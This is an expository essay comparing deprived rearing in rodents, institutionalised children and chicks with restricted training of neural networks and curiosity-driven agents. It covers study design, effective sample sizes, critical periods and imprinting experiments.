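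For rats and mice, the usual baseline is a cage with little more than food, water and bedding. Cait, Cait and colleagues (2022), in *Conventional laboratory housing increases morbidity and mortality in research rodents*, combined 214 studies of 6,495 animals to assess how these cages affect health. They excluded studies that housed the conventional animals alone and the enriched ones together, so isolation can't explain the results.

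Each difference is a *standardised mean difference*, the gap between the group averages divided by the typical spread within a group. Rats and mice in conventional cages fared worse with all five of the illnesses that had enough data. The differences ranged from 0.71 for cancer to 1.24 for signs of depression, with an overall average of 0.74. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 77% of enriched animals would be healthier than the average animal in a conventional cage. The risk of death at any given time was 48% higher in conventional cages.

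Only about a third of the studies reported that the people judging the outcomes did not know which housing an animal came from, and nine small studies with implausibly large effects suggested publication bias. The effects remained substantial after Cait and colleagues corrected for this bias. They could not identify which housing improvements mattered most. The effects of adding only a running wheel did not differ reliably from those of adding several things.

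Most of these outcomes are not about exploration, but ten of the studies measured anhedonia in animals with induced depression. It was 0.91 standard deviations worse in animals kept in conventional cages. Animals from these cages may therefore be a poor baseline for normal interest in rewards.

Standards for laboratory housing have also risen. Mieske and colleagues note that some housing considered enriched 25 years ago, such as a cage with a cardboard tube, only meets basic recommendations today. An old finding that enrichment changed nothing may therefore come from comparing two poor cages. Readers often can't check, because two-thirds of the studies in Cait and colleagues' analysis did not describe the conventional cage adequately. *Using Mice to Model Human Disease* quotes a phrase for such unreported conditions, an "uncontrolled vivarium experiment" that runs alongside the planned one.

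The same question applies to benchmarks for artificial agents. Many have one fixed layout and start every attempt in the same place, so they offer little variety. If a researcher trains one agent on a stripped-down version and another on the default version, both may explore very little, and the small difference between them could be mistaken for evidence that impoverishment does no harm. A pretrained language model isn't a neutral starting point either, because it brings expectations from its earlier training.

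It helps to report exploration as the share of everything there was to find, and to include an agent that moves at random. In Bhaskara and Wang's half-noisy grid, the random agent did better than agents trained with several of the curiosity rewards. Comparing only the curious agents would not have shown this.

### Counting independent animals and runs

Four rats in one cage share their temperature, light, noise and the temper of the most aggressive rat. If the researcher assigns housing by cage, these four rats are not four independent tests of the housing. A standard formula estimates how many independent animals they are worth:

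$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k\,m}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here $k$ is the number of cages, $m$ is the number of animals in each, and $\rho$ is the correlation between cagemates. With five cages of four rats and a correlation of 0.5, the 20 rats carry as much information as eight independent ones. If cagemates behaved identically, the 20 rats would count as five. Yet 55% of the studies with socially housed animals in Cait and colleagues' analysis used the individual animal as the unit. Littermates are not independent either, because they share parents and early care.

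Cagemates can also affect each other during the test. In Holson and colleagues' experiment, the first rat from each group cage to enter the arena froze and defecated about as much as the hanging-cage rats. Later rats from the same cage were calmer, probably because they could smell a familiar companion. Averaging over the whole cage would have made group housing look more protective than it was.

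In agent experiments, the independent unit is usually the training run. A researcher who trains five agents in each of two environments and tests each agent for 1,000 episodes has 10,000 episodes but only ten runs. The researcher should average the episodes within each run, then compare the five averages from one environment with the five from the other.

With very few runs, even a perfect separation between groups can be weak evidence. One simple test is to calculate how often randomly relabelling the runs would separate the groups as completely as the real labels do. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 252 ways, so a perfect separation has a two-sided probability of 2 in 252, or 0.8%. Six runs can be split into two groups of three in only 20 ways, so the lowest possible probability is 2 in 20, or 10%. Lyle and colleagues used three seeds per agent when they compared Pong with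 Montezuma's Revenge, which is too few to reach the conventional 5% threshold on this test.

Agents that start from the same pretrained model are like littermates. Ten runs that begin with one version of Qwen show how much the later training varies, but not whether a differently pretrained model would respond the same way.

The laboratory may be another shared influence. *Environmental Enrichment for Rats and Mice Housed in Laboratories* describes an experiment in which three laboratories tested several strains of mice with standardised care and procedures. The laboratory still affected six of the eight outcomes, and for five outcomes the differences between strains depended on which laboratory ran the test. Results might likewise differ between two teams that train the same agent with different software, so replicating a result in a second codebase is more informative than running a few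 extra seeds in the first.

### What random assignment adds

Comparisons between children from institutions and children from families are also hard to interpret because the two groups may have differed before any child entered an institution. For example, parents who give up a child may be more likely to have depression, and the child could inherit a weaker response to reward.

The Bucharest Early Intervention Project is the only randomised trial of foster care as an alternative to institutional care. It recruited 136 children aged 6 to 30 months from six institutions and assigned half to high-quality foster care, while the rest received care as usual. The project did not stop any child from leaving an institution later, and many did. By about age 12, the children assigned to foster care had spent an average of 15% of their lives in institutions, compared with 44% for the others.

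Sheridan, McLaughlin and colleagues (2018), in *Early deprivation disruption of associative learning is a developmental pathway to depression*, tested these children's response to reward at around that age. In a computer game, a cartoon animal carried 0, 1, 2 or 4 stars. The child had to press a key at the right moment to break the animal open and collect the stars, which counted toward a $10 prize. The researchers set the timing to suit each child's reaction speed. Children who respond to reward should be more accurate when four stars are at stake than when none are.

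Accuracy improved less among the children in usual care than among those in foster care (p = 0.009). The foster-care group did not differ detectably from a comparison group who had always lived with families. In another task, the children pressed numbered buttons in sequences that were either random or followed a hidden ten-step pattern. Foster care also improved learning of the pattern, but only partly closed the gap with the family group.

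Children were assigned to foster care at random, so inherited differences are unlikely to explain the results. The remaining threat is that children who dropped out might have changed the result. Each group began with about 68 children, but only 48 from foster care and 42 from usual care provided data in the star game. Sheridan and colleagues analyzed children by the group they were originally assigned to, wherever they ended up living. This preserves the benefit of random assignment but probably understates the effect of staying in an institution.

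The star game does not measure exploration. Sheridan and colleagues acknowledge that it also can't separate learning which cue predicts a reward from caring about the reward. They argue that weaker reward responses lead to depression, but the evidence for this is correlational because the children's reward responses were not randomly assigned, and foster care had no detectable effect on depression.

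A separate study without random assignment (Humphreys et al., 2015) compared exploration in 46 young people who had lived in institutions and 91 who had not. Those who had explored less and relied more on choices that had already been rewarded. Exploring earned more when the task was generous, but relying on known rewards earned more when it was restricted. Exploring less might therefore suit an environment with little to find, though it could also reflect differences that existed before the children entered care.

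Measures of exploration can be ambiguous. *Exploration is associated with socioeconomic disparities in learning and academic achievement* describes a balloon game sometimes used in this research. Each pump earns a point, but the player loses all the points for that balloon if it bursts. A player who pumps more learns more about when balloons burst but also takes more risk, so someone who stops early may lack curiosity or may just dislike losing points.

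Another kind of task avoids this by offering a choice between two options, one of which the player knows less about. *Childhood unpredictability and the development of exploration* used such a task with 78 children and repeated it with 84. Both times, children who reported a more unpredictable childhood chose the informative option less often. But unpredictability isn't the same as deprivation, and neither study assigned it at random. *Family context, directed and random exploration profiles, and child socioemotional functioning* cites research linking adversity to more *random* exploration, meaning varied choices that aren't aimed at gaining information. A measure that counts every change of choice as exploration could therefore rise with adversity even when information-seeking falls.

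Researchers routinely assign agents to training environments, so they can avoid much of the confounding in rearing studies. But comparisons between finished commercial models have the same problem as comparisons between institution-raised and family-raised children, because the models also differ in size, data and training, and no one assigned those differences at random.

### Why neglect is more than missing stimulation

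A child in an orphanage loses much more than the sights and sounds missing from the McGill isolation room. *Neglect as a Violation of Species-Expectant Experience* (McLaughlin, Sheridan and Nelson, 2017) lists cognitive, sensory, motor, linguistic and social experience, all of which a developing brain needs.

Sheridan and colleagues suggest two ways the lack of a steady caregiver could affect reward learning. Early in life, caregivers provide nearly all of a child's rewards, including food, closeness and affection, so a neglected child has fewer rewards to learn from. Caregivers also respond to what the child does. A baby who cries and is reliably picked up can learn that crying brings comfort. If help comes on a fixed schedule or not at all, the baby has little chance to learn that its actions change anything.

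In the terms used for artificial agents, a neglected child receives little reward, and their actions have few consequences. Adding variety, such as a television by the cot, would fix neither problem. This account is plausible, but the Bucharest trial can't confirm it, because foster care changed rewards, responses, language and everything else at once. Nelson and Gabard-Durnam (2020), in *Early Adversity and Critical Periods*, add that hardships often occur together and continue for years, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of any one of them or of its timing.

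*Early adversity and the development of explore-exploit tradeoffs* uses an idea from machine learning to explain how early experience could have lasting effects. A *hyperparameter* is a setting that governs how a program learns, such as how often it tries something other than its best-known option. The review proposes that early experience adjusts similar settings in children, and that adversity may speed up the shift from exploring to using what they already know. If so, a child who explores less has not necessarily lost an ability. In most artificial agents, though, a programmer fixes the hyperparameters or changes them on a schedule, so a poor environment would have to reduce exploration some other way, such as by changing the agent's weights.

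### An experiment that addresses all five problems

A researcher could test these explanations with small agents that have memory and move through simulated buildings toward an exit. The training environments would differ in three ways, giving eight combinations:

- *Reward.* The exit pays 1 point every time, or 50 points on a randomly chosen one in 50 visits. The average payment per visit is the same.
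- *Variety.* Every room looks alike, or the rooms draw on 1,000 designs. The floor plan and the length of the route stay the same.
- *Control.* The agent moves itself, or it receives the recorded observations and rewards of a yoked partner whatever it does.

The researcher would create 20 networks with different random starting weights and train a copy of each in all eight environments, 160 runs in total, much like dividing every litter among all the cages. Each run would have the same number of steps and weight updates. Agents that are rarely rewarded might still learn the route more slowly and therefore reach the exit less often, so the researcher should also report how much reward each agent received. The researcher could then repeat the experiment with an RND bonus, since curious agents may respond differently.

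Testing would take place in a new building with five side rooms, all equally far from the entrance. The agent would lose a point for entering one room, gain a point for entering another, and find only an unfamiliar object in a third. These three rooms correspond to the aversive, rewarding and neutral stimuli that Meagher and Mason gave their mink. The fourth room has a screen showing a pattern the agent could learn to predict, and the fifth has a screen showing random symbols. The researcher would shuffle the positions of the rooms for every test.

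Half of the tests would start inside the new building. In the other half, a door would open from the training building, so the agent could enter gradually and retreat. Every observation, in training and in the test, would show the average value of the exit, which the researcher would set high in some tests and low in others. Each test would use a fresh copy of the trained agent, so no test could influence another. Some copies would keep learning, and others would have frozen weights.

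The researcher would mainly measure the share of the rooms and objects each agent finds, the number of steps it stays idle before finding everything, and the time it spends in each side room. The first 100 steps would be recorded separately from the next 900. Finally, each agent and an untrained copy of the same network would learn an easy task with one fork and a guaranteed reward. An agent that moves at random and a program that knows the floor plan would serve as baselines.

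| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Idle after a sudden start, but not after entering by the door | The change of surroundings |
| Explores when the exit is worth little, but not when it is worth a lot | Pursuit of the known reward |
| Idle in every version, but learns the easy task as fast as the untrained copy | A learned habit of not exploring |
| Learns the easy task more slowly than the untrained copy | Some loss of the ability to learn |
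| Leaves the learnable screen but stays at the random one | Degenerate novelty-seeking |

The displayed value would be less informative for the yoked agents, because they never had a chance to learn that their actions could bring the exit closer. The easy task is a better guide than the displayed value for these agents.

The analysis would average each run's tests and then compare copies that began with the same weights. With 20 sets of matched copies, the experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of two-thirds of a standard deviation between two environments. The same design for language models would require 20 separately pretrained models, which few laboratories could afford, and 20 runs from a single model would show only how that model responds.

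## Neural networks and artificial agents reared on restricted input

Researchers have applied restricted rearing to machines in two ways. Some train a network on degraded images first and clear ones later, similar to the change in a child's vision after cataract surgery. Others train agents in a virtual copy of a bare chamber that housed newborn chicks, so the agents and chicks see nearly the same things. Both methods avoid some of the confounds in animal rearing, such as the effects of handling and fear of new places.

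### Blur that ends too late

A kitten that has one eye kept closed early in life can permanently lose sharp vision in that eye, whereas closing the eye later does little harm. Biologists call this vulnerable time a *critical period* and attribute it to biochemical changes in the brain. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) asked whether an artificial neural network, which has no such biochemistry, would also have a critical period.

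Researchers trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. At first they blurred every picture by shrinking it from 32 by 32 pixels to 8 by 8 and enlarging it again. After a number of epochs that varied between networks, they switched to clear pictures and trained for 160 more. Every network therefore saw the clear pictures equally often, however long the blur had lasted.

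If the blur continued past the first 40 to 60 epochs, the final network was much less accurate, making up to three times as many errors as one trained only on clear pictures. In another test, Achille and colleagues blurred the pictures for 40 epochs and varied when the blur began. It did the most harm when it began around epoch 30, while the network was still improving fast, and had little or no effect when it began later.

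The type of deficit mattered too. Turning the pictures upside down or shuffling the category labels did no lasting harm. Replacing the pictures with random noise did some lasting harm, but less than blurring them. Achille and colleagues suggest that the network learns nothing about photographs from noise, but wrongly learns from blurred pictures that photographs have no fine detail. They note that, similarly, rearing animals in complete darkness can lengthen the critical period and do less damage than distorted vision in the light.

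To find out what had changed inside the network, they measured how strongly its answers depended on its connections, using the trace of the Fisher information:

$$\mathrm{tr}(F) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_w(y \mid x)}\left[\left\| \nabla_w \log p_w(y \mid x) \right\|^2\right]$$

Here $w$ is the network's weights, $x$ is a picture and $p_w(y \mid x)$ is the probability the network assigns to category $y$. The value is low if small changes to the weights hardly alter these probabilities. In normal training, the value rose steeply and then fell, even though accuracy kept rising slowly. The network's sensitivity to blur rose and fell at about the same times.

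With clear pictures, the middle layers carried most of this information. Blur shifted it to the last layers, which deal with a picture's overall layout. When the blur ended early, the network partly shifted back, but when it ended late, the middle layers stayed underdeveloped. Achille and colleagues conclude that the network had lost the ability to reorganise. This fits their measurements, but they inferred it from two curves that move together, and a simpler cause could produce the same loss of accuracy.

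### Whether the damage is permanent

One such cause is the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. In the main experiment it shrank by 3% every epoch and was below 5% of its starting value after 100 epochs, so a network whose input stayed blurred until then had to learn the fine detail in very small steps.

Achille and colleagues anticipated this objection and found a critical period with a constant learning rate as well. But that rate was one-fiftieth of the main experiment's starting rate, so those networks also took small steps throughout.

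In *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, Pawlak (2025) repeated the main experiment and found the same loss of accuracy. Pawlak then reset the learning rate to its starting value when the clear pictures began, and the gap nearly disappeared. The larger the reset rate, the better the network recovered. Much of the apparently permanent damage therefore came from the training schedule, at least for this type of network and these photographs.

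Pawlak also tested a deficit closer to an environment with few distinct states. The network trained first on only 1,000 clear pictures, 2% of the collection, and then on all of them. Without a reset, this did more lasting harm than even severe distortion of the whole collection, but a reset removed the harm entirely. Too little variety can therefore harm a network more than poor image quality, though here it was also easier to repair.

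Resetting the learning rate worked less well when only some categories had been degraded. The network confused those categories with others, but its overall accuracy could remain high, so reporting only the average would hide this confusion.

Results from other experiments conflict on whether early blur is harmful. Some researchers think a baby's blurred vision helps it learn overall shapes first. *Blurred Images Lead to Bad Local Minima* (2019) tested this by training one network on blurred pictures for 250 epochs and then on a mixture of blurred and sharp ones for 500. A network that trained only on the mixture did better, even though the test included blurred pictures. *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations* (2025) argues that blur may be useful if the pictures gradually sharpen, because the network may then cope better with distorted images. Achille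 and colleagues' test of accuracy on clear pictures would not detect that benefit.

*Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) found critical periods even in much simpler systems, networks whose layers only add and multiply. These periods depended on the number of layers and the structure of the data. The paper's explanation is that sources of input compete, and the one the network learns from first can crowd out the other. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) imitated a cataract in one eye by blurring the input to one of a network's two pathways, and found critical periods for combining the two inputs.

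According to *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024), the effect in linear networks is different from a general loss of the ability to learn. One half of the network has a defect and the other half compensates, so the network goes on relying on the half that worked. A person who favours one hand after an injury may do the same without having lost the ability to use the other. (The comparison is only an illustration.)

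None of these networks chose what to look at, so they could not become passive or seek novelty. Early training also seems to matter for agents that act. In simulated walking and running tasks, *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that agents lost plasticity mostly at the very beginning, and lost more when their observations were noisy.

### A chamber with one object

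Justin Wood's group at Indiana University studies animals and agents that choose where to go. The animals are chicks, which can walk on their first day and don't need a parent. They hatch in darkness and live alone in a chamber with screens on two opposite walls. For the first week, the only object a chick sees is a virtual one that rocks back and forth on one of the screens, turning through 60 degrees every six seconds. The object switches screens every two hours.

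Newly hatched birds *imprint*, or form a lasting attachment to something they see early in life, usually their mother. In this chamber they imprint on the virtual object. During the second week, the researchers test the attachment by showing the object on one screen and nothing on the other and recording where the chick spends its time.

Pak, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition*, built a copy of the chamber in a video-game engine and trained agents in it. Each agent had a virtual body with a camera on its head, and could move forward or back, turn, or stay still. A small image network encoded the camera's images for a policy trained with PPO. The agent's only reward was intrinsic and came from ICM, RND or *contrastive curiosity*, which gives a larger reward the further an image's features lie from those of earlier images.

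Pak and colleagues trained 312 agents, 104 with each reward, for a million steps apiece. They then froze the weights, to imitate the end of the chicks' critical period for imprinting, and gave the agents the same tests. These are the average shares of time spent near the object when the other screen was blank:

| Subjects | Time near the familiar object |
|---|---|
| Chicks | 88% |
| Agents with ICM | 67% |
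| Agents with RND | 59% |
| Agents with contrastive curiosity | 50% |

Every chick imprinted, compared with 37% of the agents. The agents differed from each other far more than the chicks did, although all the agents had the same design and surroundings. Agents with contrastive curiosity showed no preference on average.

A reward for novelty can create attachment to a familiar object. In a white room, a moving object is the least predictable thing to look at, so a curious agent can learn to approach it. Once the agent's weights are frozen, it keeps approaching the object even if the object no longer surprises it. In *Imprinting in autonomous artificial agents using deep reinforcement learning*, Lee, Wood and Wood found that curious agents raised together also developed imprinting, without a reward for staying close to one another.

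### New views and new backgrounds

In a harder test, Pak and colleagues showed the familiar object on one screen and an unfamiliar one of the same size and colour on the other. The familiar object appeared from twelve viewpoint ranges, eleven of them new. The unfamiliar object always appeared from the viewpoint used in training, so in most trials it was the closer match, pixel by pixel, to what the subject remembered, and a subject that only compared images would go to the wrong screen.

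When shown new views of their object, 87% of the chicks recognised it, compared with only 5% of the agents. Another 21% of the agents preferred the unfamiliar object. Pak and colleagues interpret this as a preference for familiarity rather than novelty, because these agents went to the picture that looked most like the old one.

In *A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation*, Garimella, Pak and colleagues (2024) changed the background instead. They reared chicks and agents with one object rotating in front of one scene, then had them choose between that object and a new one against familiar or unfamiliar scenes. The chicks chose the familiar object well above chance in every combination of backgrounds. The agents relied heavily on the background, and the basic version scored at chance whenever the two backgrounds were both familiar or both new.

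Instead of curiosity rewards, these agents earned reward in proportion to how much of their view the object filled, so an object that covered a quarter of the view earned 0.25 points per step. This made them approach the object much more reliably than Pak and colleagues' agents had. In each of the six main versions, at least 26 of 30 agents learned to approach it. The weak preferences in the earlier study therefore probably came from the curiosity rewards, though the two studies also used different stimuli and image networks.

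A stronger motive to approach did not improve recognition. Garimella and colleagues tried larger image networks, a retina-like motion filter, a policy with memory, ten times as much training, and image networks pretrained on large collections of pictures. None of these agents solved the task, even though some of the pretrained networks separated the object from the background internally.

The training may be part of the reason. The object never appeared without its background, so an agent received the same reward for approaching the whole picture as for approaching the object, though only approaching the object would work later. Similarly, an agent that always finds a prize in the same box has no reason to look in the others. Chicks face the same ambiguity but resolve it correctly, perhaps because their brains group things that move together.

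### Enough information to learn from

The chamber contained enough information for a network to learn to recognise the object. Lee, Gujarathi and Wood (2021), in *Controlled-rearing studies of newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, recorded 10,000 images for each rearing condition as an agent moved randomly through the virtual chamber, and kept only those that showed the object. They trained image networks on these images without labels. The best networks recognised objects from new viewpoints about as well as the chicks, which scored 69%.

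The comparison favours the networks. Lee and colleagues trained an extra layer on labelled pictures of both objects to get the networks' answers, whereas nobody had told the chicks which object was which. Only the chicks had to walk to a screen. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Pandey, Lee and colleagues, 2024) extended the result to more kinds of network. Those that learned by treating images close together in time as related also tended to do well or badly on the same viewpoints as the chicks.

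Pak and colleagues therefore suspect that their agents' main weakness was in memory, decisions and action, not vision. The amount of experience may also matter. Lee and colleagues estimate that an animal's visual system takes in roughly ten training images per second. At that rate, a million steps correspond to about 28 hours, while a chick awake for its whole first week would take in about six million images. Longer training did not help Garimella and colleagues' agents with new backgrounds, but it might still help with new viewpoints.

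Chicks also start learning before they hatch. Waves of spontaneous activity cross the retina of an unhatched chick and may prepare its brain for seeing. In *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026) simulated these waves and used them to train transformers, a type of network that starts without any tendency to detect edges or shapes. The early layers became sensitive to edges and the later ones to shapes. The agents in the virtual chamber had no such preparation, so their history differed from the chicks' even though what they saw after "hatching" was matched. *Flexible Brains + Structured Bodies* argues that the body shapes learning throughout, first through this early activity and later by structuring what the animal sees.

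A bare chamber can also limit what chicks learn to recognise. In *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features*, chicks learned to recognise a virtual object with surfaces but not one that was only a line drawing.

### Searching for an object they had never seen hidden

Chicks seem to know some things without seeing examples after hatching. Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024), in *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, raised eight chicks for four days with an object that moved around a virtual room but never passed behind anything. Then two screens rose from the virtual floor, and the object went behind one and stayed there for two minutes. In the first minute, all eight chicks spent more time near the screen hiding the object.

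A chick could pass this test by going to where the object had disappeared. In a harder version, one of the screens slid in front of the object in the middle of the room, then moved to one side with the object hidden behind it. The object had now disappeared in the middle, but seven of the eight chicks still favoured the correct side.

Wood and colleagues also raised four chicks in a world where any object that went behind one screen came out from behind the other. After thousands of these events, the chicks still searched behind the screen where the object had disappeared, as did four chicks raised in a normal world. This group had only the simpler kind of test, so they could have just been going to where they last saw the object. Other chicks, which had seen objects move in visible jumps, did develop trouble with hidden objects, so experience can affect this ability.

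In animal tests, loss of interest is often hard to tell from forgetting. The method deals with this by starting a trial only when the chick walked toward its object. As a result, the scores describe chicks only when they were already motivated.

### Curious fish that stay with their own group

Curiosity can also produce an attachment to companions. In *Parallel development of social preferences in fish and machines*, McGraw, Lee and Wood (2023) modelled their study on an experiment in which young zebrafish came to prefer the colouring of the fish they had grown up with. They raised four orange and four blue artificial fish in separate white virtual cups, with ICM as their only reward. After a million steps, they froze the weights and placed each fish between an orange group and a blue group.

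The artificial fish spent an average of 85.9% of their time near the familiar colour. Five spent more than 90% there, and the other three between 55% and 63%. These figures don't quite agree, since the average would be only about 85% even if the five had spent all their time there. When all eight swam together, each stayed closer to fish of its own colour. However, the four fish in each cup had trained together and shaped each other's experience, so the eight fish don't provide independent tests.

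McGraw and colleagues explain that the other fish were the most unpredictable things in an otherwise empty cup. Curiosity therefore led each fish to learn to approach its companions, and freezing the weights turned this into a preference for the familiar. They expect that fish that kept learning would keep seeking unpredictable things and probably would not develop the preference. They did not test this, but could easily do so by leaving some copies unfrozen.

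### What the preference says about motivation

With learning frozen, the fish and chick agents travel to reach what they already know, so they are neither passive nor seeking novelty. An observer who saw only the test could conclude that they avoid surprise, although training had rewarded them for seeking it. If the cup had contained something more unpredictable than other fish, such as a noisy TV, the same behaviour might have had a different cause, because the fish might have become attached to the TV.

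The agents and the chicks saw similar things, so a difference between them is less likely to come from their surroundings. But the experiments did not compare chicks or agents with others of their kind raised in a richer chamber, so they can't show whether a bare chamber weakened or strengthened motivation. The agents also had only one thing to pursue, whereas a chick gets hungry, thirsty and cold, as Garimella and colleagues acknowledge.

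The scores reveal little about how much a subject explored. Garimella and colleagues divided the time near the familiar object by the time near either object:

$$\text{score} = \frac{t_{\text{familiar}}}{t_{\text{familiar}} + t_{\text{new}}}$$

An agent that spends 80% of a trial beside the familiar object and 20% beside the new one scores 80%. So does an agent that stands idle in the middle for 90% of the trial, then spends 8% beside the familiar object and 2% beside the new one. A score of 50% could come from an agent that wandered aimlessly or from one that inspected both objects with equal care.

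The researchers recorded each agent's position at every step and could use these data to calculate how much of the chamber it visited and how long it stood still. In the hidden-object study, the number of trials each chick started would be a rough measure of how keen it was to reach its object, and of whether that keenness faded over the six days of testing.
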